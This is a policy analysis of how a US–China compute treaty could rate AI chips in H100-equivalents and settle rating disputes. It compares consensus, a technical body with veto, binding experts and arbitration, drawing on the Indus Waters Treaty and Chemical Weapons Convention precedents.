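The best arrangement may be to start with the highest plausible value and switch to the formula once the maker has delivered working samples and complete documents. The maker could then lower the chip's rating by cooperating, and its rival could not keep the rating high by stalling. If the formula clearly underrates the chip, however, the maker would stall after the switch.

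### Whether to correct the count retroactively

Much of that incentive disappears if the final rating applies to every chip, including those already installed. Suppose a country buys a million chips evenly over 24 months, and their rating rises from 4 to 5 after nine months. If the correction covers only later purchases, the total is:

375,000 × 4 + 625,000 × 5 = 4,625,000

At the final rating, the million chips should count as 5,000,000, so the treaty would permanently undercount their capacity by 7.5%. The error would be larger if the country rushed to buy chips before the correction.

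Retroactive correction seems fair here because the buyers knew the rating was provisional. They have a weaker claim to grandfathering than owners of chips whose final rating the parties later revise. But a country that relied on the official number should not be found in violation for the months before the correction. Unless the maker had hidden capacity, the country could have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to get back under its cap, during which it could not add chips.

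When the final rating is lower than the provisional one, the country immediately regains the room to install more chips, but nothing makes up for the months it went without them. In the example with a provisional rating of 8, it could have installed 200,000 chips from the start instead of 125,000.

### The case against frequent revision

The most practical objection to two reviews a year is that they could easily change the rules in the middle of a project. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan their infrastructure three to 12 months before a training run, which then typically takes another two to six months. They suggest that regulators publish a non-binding projected range for future thresholds to show developers what to expect.

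Data centres need longer notice. Suppose a country commits to building a data centre three years before it opens, and yearly revisions could each raise the rating of its chips by up to 10%. In the worst case, the chips would count for 1.33 times as much (1.1³) on opening day, so a cautious government would leave a quarter of its allowance unused. If ratings were revised only once in those three years, by up to 10%, it would need to leave only 9% unused, although a revision after a long gap would probably be larger.

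Frequent revision also gives governments more chances to bargain. France and Germany treated an update of the EU threshold as a way to help their own companies, even though they are allies within one legal system. In a treaty between rivals, either side could refuse a sensible correction until it got a concession on something else.

These objections apply mainly to changes in the formula. Rating a new chip under a formula the parties have already accepted leaves much less to renegotiate. The parties could therefore rate chips continuously, review thresholds every year and limit formula changes to one every two years, with a year's notice. An emergency procedure, such as the 30-day power in the MIRI draft, could cover sudden breakthroughs. The year's notice would give countries more time to stockpile chips that the old formula underrates, so any grandfathering would need an early cut-off date.

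## Who decides when a new chip has no agreed rating?

An independent expert should decide how fast a disputed chip runs, while the two governments keep control of the formula that turns speed into a rating. If the governments have to agree on both the speed and the formula, either can leave a rating unsettled for as long as the default rule favours that government.

Suppose China declares a new Huawei accelerator at 1.0 H100-equivalent and has already installed 500,000 of them. The United States says the correct rating is 1.6. The capacity in dispute is:

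500,000 × (1.6 − 1.0) = 300,000 H100-equivalents

This is about a third of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 and would have cost about $9 billion at 2025 prices. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 300,000 H100s could perform the 10^24 operations of a banned training run in less than two hours.

### What the two governments disagree about

The MIRI draft's formula applies to any chip that has a speed and a bit length, including the Huawei chip. The governments could still reach different ratings in at least three ways.

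| Subject of the dispute | China's argument for 1.0 | US argument for 1.6 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the chip's specifications | it performs 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit | new firmware could raise that to 1,582 | tests on samples |
| the meaning of the formula | 16-bit speed counts: 989 ÷ 989 | the highest TPP counts: 6,330 in 4-bit × 4 ÷ 15,824 | a ruling on the treaty's text |
| whether the formula is still suitable | the TPP is 15,824 in every format | faster memory and links let it do the training work of 1.6 H100s | negotiation |

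An engineer could answer the firmware question in a few weeks. No test could show which number format the drafters meant, and the last dispute is about whether to change the treaty. A government might also describe its complaint in whichever way would send it to the friendliest judge.

### If both governments must agree

When a rating requires consensus, the default rule determines which side can wait without losing out. The table shows how China's 500,000 chips would count during a deadlock. It also shows who would benefit if the disputed chip came from Nvidia, with the United States declaring a rating of 1.0 and China claiming 1.6.

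| Default rule | Total for the 500,000 chips | Who gains from delay: Huawei chip | Who gains from delay: Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| the maker's figure | 500,000 | China | United States |
| the rival's figure | 800,000 | United States | China |
| the midpoint | 650,000 | depends on the true rating | depends on the true rating |
| no use until the parties agree | 0 | United States | China |

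If the maker's figure applies, China already has what it wants and will accept a higher rating only in return for something else. The disputed capacity would also grow during the talks, by 30,000 H100-equivalents a month if China installed another 50,000 chips each month.

Using the midpoint encourages exaggeration, although it looks fairer. If the United States claimed 2.2 instead of 1.6, the midpoint would rise from 1.3 to 1.6.

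The same default can also affect the two countries differently, because Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. If both companies' totals were too low by the same proportion as in this case, 13.8 million American H100-equivalents and 528,000 Chinese ones would go uncounted. China would have good reason to reject a default based on the maker's figure, even though that default would help it in the Huawei case.

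If the ratings of a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip were disputed at the same time, the two governments could agree to accept each other's figure of 1.0. If the correct rating for both chips was 1.6, 600,000 H100-equivalents would go uncounted. Other countries that relied on the limits would have no say in the deal.

The option of going to an outside expert changes the bargaining even if neither government uses it. Suppose both governments expect an expert to rate the Huawei chip at about 1.4, and each would concede 0.05 to avoid the tests. China would then accept any rating up to 1.45 and the United States any rating down to 1.35, so they could agree on a rating between 1.35 and 1.45. Without the expert, China would have little reason to move from 1.0.

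### If a technical body proposes and either government can veto

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives this work to a Coalition Technical Body, whose Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, oversees the technical body. The Council makes its own decisions only by consensus, so a proposed change fails if its members disagree. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

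If the Director-General proposed a definition that put the Huawei chip at 1.6, China could veto it and the old rule would remain. That would settle the matter unless the two sides disagreed about whether the formula uses 16-bit speed or the highest TPP, in which case each would say that the old rule supported its own number.

The draft has no national cap, so the rating mainly affects how many chips an owner may keep in an unmonitored cluster. The limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which allows 16 of the Huawei chips under China's rating and 10 under the American one.

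The Director-General may make urgent changes without waiting for the Council when inaction would pose a security risk. These changes last 30 days unless the Council approves them. They can cover only training thresholds, the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, so they cannot set a chip's rating. The Director-General could get the same effect as a higher rating by cutting the cluster limit from 16 to 10 H100-equivalents, but the cut would also apply to owners of H100s, whose rating nobody disputes.

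Under the draft's dispute procedure, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge an American complaint and five days to explain. According to If Anyone Builds It, the drafters took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and thought even five might be too long. The Council could then ask the technical body for more documents, closed technical meetings and a recommendation.

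After that, the procedure again depends on consensus. The Council can order a country to give up hardware only after finding a violation, and China would have to agree to that finding. The United States could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the Council must approve that by consensus too. Both the country that asked and the country being visited must also approve the inspectors.

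The United States would also have some leverage, because the technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips. On a literal reading, an American veto could keep new Huawei chips at the factory, and China could block new Nvidia chips in the same way. Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they also give transfers between parties a presumption of approval.

New chips might be rare under this treaty, because it bans research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Disputes could still arise over chips that companies had already designed when the treaty took effect, or over older chips that nobody had rated.

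Because of the veto, a serious dispute goes back to the two governments. The technical body could still help by publishing its own estimate. If it reported 1.5, China could keep the rating at 1.0 but would find it harder to persuade other countries that the American complaint was unreasonable.

### If an expert's decision binds both governments

Under a binding procedure, either government could ask for an expert without the other's consent. The expert would take samples, hear both sides and issue a rating by a fixed date.

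An expert who chose a number between the two claims would encourage both sides to exaggerate. The treaty could instead require the expert to choose whichever of the two figures is closer to the test result. If the result were 1.4, the American figure of 1.6 would win, because it is off by 0.2 and China's by 0.4. If China had declared 1.3, its figure would have won. The final rating may still be wrong, so this method suits small disputes better than large ones.

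It is uncertain whether rivals would obey such an expert. The most useful precedent is the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, under which India and Pakistan share a river system. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, which flow into Pakistan, if the plants meet detailed design limits. A commission with one member from each country handles questions first. Either commissioner can then send an unresolved technical "difference" to a neutral expert appointed by the World Bank, which helped negotiate the treaty. The Bank describes the expert's decision as binding. A more serious "dispute" can go to a court of arbitration.

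The procedure produced a decision in 2007, when a neutral expert requested by Pakistan ruled on India's Baglihar plant, according to India's Ministry of Water Resources. The current case, over the Kishenganga and Ratle plants, has gone much worse.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 | India asks for an expert; Pakistan asks for arbitration over the same plants |
| October 2022 | the World Bank starts both proceedings after a long pause |
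| January 2025 | the expert rules that he may decide the questions India submitted |
| April 2025 | the expert declines to restrict construction; later that month India suspends the treaty |
| Mid-2025 | India withdraws from the expert's proceedings |
| August 2026 | the arbitrators order limits on construction at Ratle; India rejects the order |
| July 2027 | expected date of the expert's decision |

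India and Pakistan disagreed about whether the plants' technical features broke the treaty, and each chose the procedure it preferred. The World Bank (2022) made appointments for both cases. India objected that one country cannot start arbitration alone, but the arbitrators went ahead. Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) defends India's reading, arguing that a difference becomes a dispute only if both commissioners agree or the expert decides that it is one.

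China and the United States could have the same argument over the Huawei case, with China calling it a question of measurement for an engineer and the United States calling it a question of interpretation for lawyers. The treaty should let one person, probably the expert, decide within days which kind of question a dispute raises.

The expert, Michel Lino, could not stop India from building while he considered the case. Pakistan had asked him to get India to promise not to pour certain concrete until after his second site visit. In April 2025 he replied that his power to run the proceedings did not cover construction, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026). He expected India to start, and possibly finish, the spillway and intakes before he ruled, and warned that India might then have to modify finished work. A chip treaty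 can avoid this problem with a provisional rating, because the disputed chips would count from the first day.

India suspended the treaty after an attack in Kashmir killed 26 people and India identified two of the three attackers as Pakistani. Pakistan denied involvement. India then asked Lino to pause the case. He refused because a pause would let one country decide by itself when proceedings stopped and resumed. India stopped taking part in the case it had brought, and in November 2025 Lino met in Vienna with only Pakistan present.

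This is weaker evidence against binding experts than it seems. India had no obvious grievance against Lino, and in January 2025 it welcomed his ruling on his own powers as a vindication, according to The Wire's *Vindicates Stance India Welcomes Neutral Expert's Statement on Indus Waters Treaty*. The attack and the wider conflict caused the suspension and would probably have disrupted a consensus procedure too. The delay is stronger evidence against binding experts, because almost 11 years will have passed between India's request and the expected decision, including six before anyone was appointed.

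### If arbitrators interpret the treaty

Arbitrators are better suited to deciding what a formula means, because one ruling can settle the question for later cases. The Indus court has done this for pondage, the water a plant may store temporarily to generate power when it is most needed. The permitted amount is calculated partly from figures India supplies, including the plant's capacity and expected generating schedule, so an unrealistic schedule could justify a larger reservoir.

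In May 2026 the arbitrators unanimously required India to use "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projections, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Indus Waters Western Rivers Arbitration* (2026). The projections must match how the plant will run, and India may not choose them to inflate the result. A schedule is presumed acceptable if the plant supplies power during peak demand and follows actual demand through the week. Otherwise India must justify it with specific data.

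A compute treaty could use the same approach for declared speeds. It could presume that a declaration was correct if it matched the speed in Huawei's sales documents and product manuals. If the declared speed was lower, Huawei would have to explain the difference.

General rulings also discourage opportunistic arguments. Suppose the United States persuades arbitrators to count the highest TPP in any format, which raises the Huawei chip's rating to 1.6 H100-equivalents. The same ruling would raise Nvidia's Rubin from 4.0 to 8.8. For 500,000 Rubins, that adds 2.4 million H100-equivalents to the American total, eight times what the United States gained in the Huawei case. A government whose argument will also apply to its own chips has reason to choose one it can defend for every chip. If each chip were negotiated separately, it could argue for TPP for one chip and 16-bit speed for another.

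The arbitrators also had a power that Lino lacked. On 31 August 2026 they barred India from building Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after his decision, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) says they also ordered India to report changes to its construction schedule but refused two of Pakistan's other requests.

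But arbitration is slow. The Indus arbitrators heard India's objections to their authority in May 2023 and gave their main interpretation of the design rules in August 2025. If the Huawei case took as long, most of the chips would have shipped before the ruling. It would be better to ask arbitrators about an ambiguous definition as soon as someone notices it than to wait for a dispute about a particular chip.

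### How nerve agents joined the chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure that falls between requiring consensus and letting an expert make a binding decision. Its schedules list chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Scher and colleagues point out that the convention makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments, and they suggest adding similar wording to their own draft.

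A government sends a proposed change to the head of the organisation that runs the convention, who reports on its likely effects within 60 days. The organisation's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council supports the change, it passes unless a member state objects within another 90 days. After an objection, the conference of all member states decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later. If every stage takes its full time and nobody objects, the procedure lasts about a year.

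Governments first changed the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in 2019. The previous year, an attacker in Salisbury, England, had used a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these chemicals, and Russia made its own proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

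The episode is encouraging for consensus, since Russia and the Western governments agreed even though relations between them were very poor. But the conference could have voted, so no government could be sure of blocking the change forever, and this may have made a compromise more attractive. A treaty controlled by two countries has no other voters who could override one country's objection.

Novichoks were also an easier case than chips. No government publicly claimed a right to keep them as weapons, while China would have 500,000 accelerators in daily use. The convention also bans any toxic chemical as a weapon, scheduled or not, so using Novichoks was illegal even before they were listed. Under a compute treaty, provisional ratings would similarly keep disputed chips in the count.

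### The case for consensus and the case for an expert

Supporters of consensus can argue that computing capacity may affect a country's military power and economy for decades. No American or Chinese leader would want to tell the public that a foreign engineer had cut the country's allowance by 300,000 H100-equivalents, and a binding procedure would be useless if neither country would sign it. A government that can veto a bad decision also has less reason to leave the whole treaty, and one that has accepted a rating is more likely to respect it.

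Supporters of letting an expert decide can reply that consensus gives control to whichever government the default favours. If the maker's figure applies by default, the United States is bound by a rating of 1.0 that it never agreed to, until China agrees to change it. The US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission often ran into this problem when an answer would have required one side to give up a weapon.

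| Who decides | Probable time for the Huawei case | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| both governments | no limit | choosing or replacing a formula | rewards whoever the default favours |
| technical body subject to veto | weeks for a proposal, then no limit | drafting definitions and giving public estimates | a veto restores the deadlock |
| binding expert | two or three months, if the treaty sets deadlines | measuring a chip and checking its declaration | the loser may reject the result |
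| arbitrators | a year or more | interpreting an unclear definition | most of the chips may ship first |

The argument for letting the expert decide is stronger when the governments disagree about the chip's specifications, such as whether firmware can unlock more speed. The expert can settle that by testing the chip, and the governments give up little control over policy by agreeing in advance to accept the result. If they disagree about whether memory bandwidth should count, the argument for consensus is stronger, because they can't determine by measurement how strict the treaty should be.

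Writing the boundary between these questions into the treaty would also protect the expert. In an August 2025 ruling on the Indus treaty, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, arbitrators held that an expert's decision on a matter outside their powers is not binding. If a chip expert decided that TPP was a poor measure and rated the Huawei chip by its training speed, China could reasonably ignore the result.

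### Who could be neutral, and where they would test the chip

Neutral chip experts are probably harder to find than neutral dam experts. Lino is the president of the international dam engineers' association, according to NatStrat's *Indus Waters Dispute India's Strategic Victory in Neutral Expert Proceedings*, and many dam engineers have never worked for India or Pakistan. Few people can test a leading accelerator properly, and many of them have worked for Nvidia, Huawei or their suppliers and customers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Taiwan's engineers know the subject best, but China would be very unlikely to accept a Taiwanese expert.

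The organisation that appoints the expert needs to be neutral too. The World Bank caused a long delay by pausing the appointments, then lost some of India's trust by resuming them. India complained that the decision to start both proceedings might cast doubt on the Bank's impartiality.

The parties could avoid relying on anyone's discretion by agreeing on a list of 15 experts when they sign the treaty. In a dispute, each government would have three days to remove up to five names, and a public lottery would choose three experts from the rest. At least five names would remain for the lottery, which would go ahead even if one government refused to take part.

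Experts should take samples from installed machines, since Huawei could prepare slower chips especially for the test. If 10% of the 500,000 chips ran faster than declared, a random sample of 30 would very probably include one:

1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

The tests could take place in Huawei's laboratory, where its engineers could help, but the company would control the power supply, cooling and software. The January 2026 US export rule requires a laboratory in the United States, which suits a national rule, but China would not accept it for a treaty. A laboratory in a third country would be easier for both sides to accept, especially if each could keep its own seals on the samples. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. This would take longer to set up, but the parties could also test large linked systems there.

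Each government would want to check the expert's work, so some information has to leave the laboratory. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026) show how Lino handled this when he engaged specialists to simulate water and sediment at the two plants. Both governments can read the specialists' written instructions, and both receive the models and all the underlying data. The specialists may not decide anything, and they may never comment publicly on the case or work on another project involving these plants.

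A chip expert could share the test programs, settings and results in the same way, but not the chip's layout or unreleased firmware. If the rating depended on secret evidence, such as a disabled part of the chip, one security-cleared engineer from each government could examine that evidence in the laboratory without taking copies. The public would see the rating and the main reasons for it. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* lists redacted versions of many of Lino's letters, so outsiders can follow a case even when some details stay secret.

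### If a government rejects the result

Suppose the experts rate the Huawei chip at 1.5 and China rejects the rating. No court could force China to recount its chips. India called the August 2026 ruling void and said it would not affect its projects, and its terms had not changed by October, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026).

Even so, a ruling can matter without enforcement, because it shows other countries which government broke its promise. It also gives the winner a basis for calculating a proportionate response. At a rating of 1.5, China would have 250,000 uncounted H100-equivalents. The treaty could let the United States add the same amount until China complied, much as World Trade Organization rules let a country respond to an illegal trade barrier with tariffs of equivalent value. This would restore the balance between the two countries, but it would also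 increase the total computing power that the treaty was meant to limit.

Under the MIRI draft, every training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If China disputed a chip's rating, the United States could refuse to approve runs on that chip until China accepted the rating, without restricting other Chinese data centres. China could retaliate by blocking American runs, so the treaty should allow such refusals only after an expert has ruled on the chip's rating, and only for runs on that chip.

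China could also leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice and calls for a departing country to hand over its monitored clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government angry enough to withdraw over a rating would probably not do that. The draft then allows other countries to use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force if they have credible evidence that the departing country is trying to build superintelligence. Those threats are far too severe for a dispute over whether a chip counts as 1.0 or 1.5. China would know that, without a smaller penalty, the United States might do nothing about a wrong rating.
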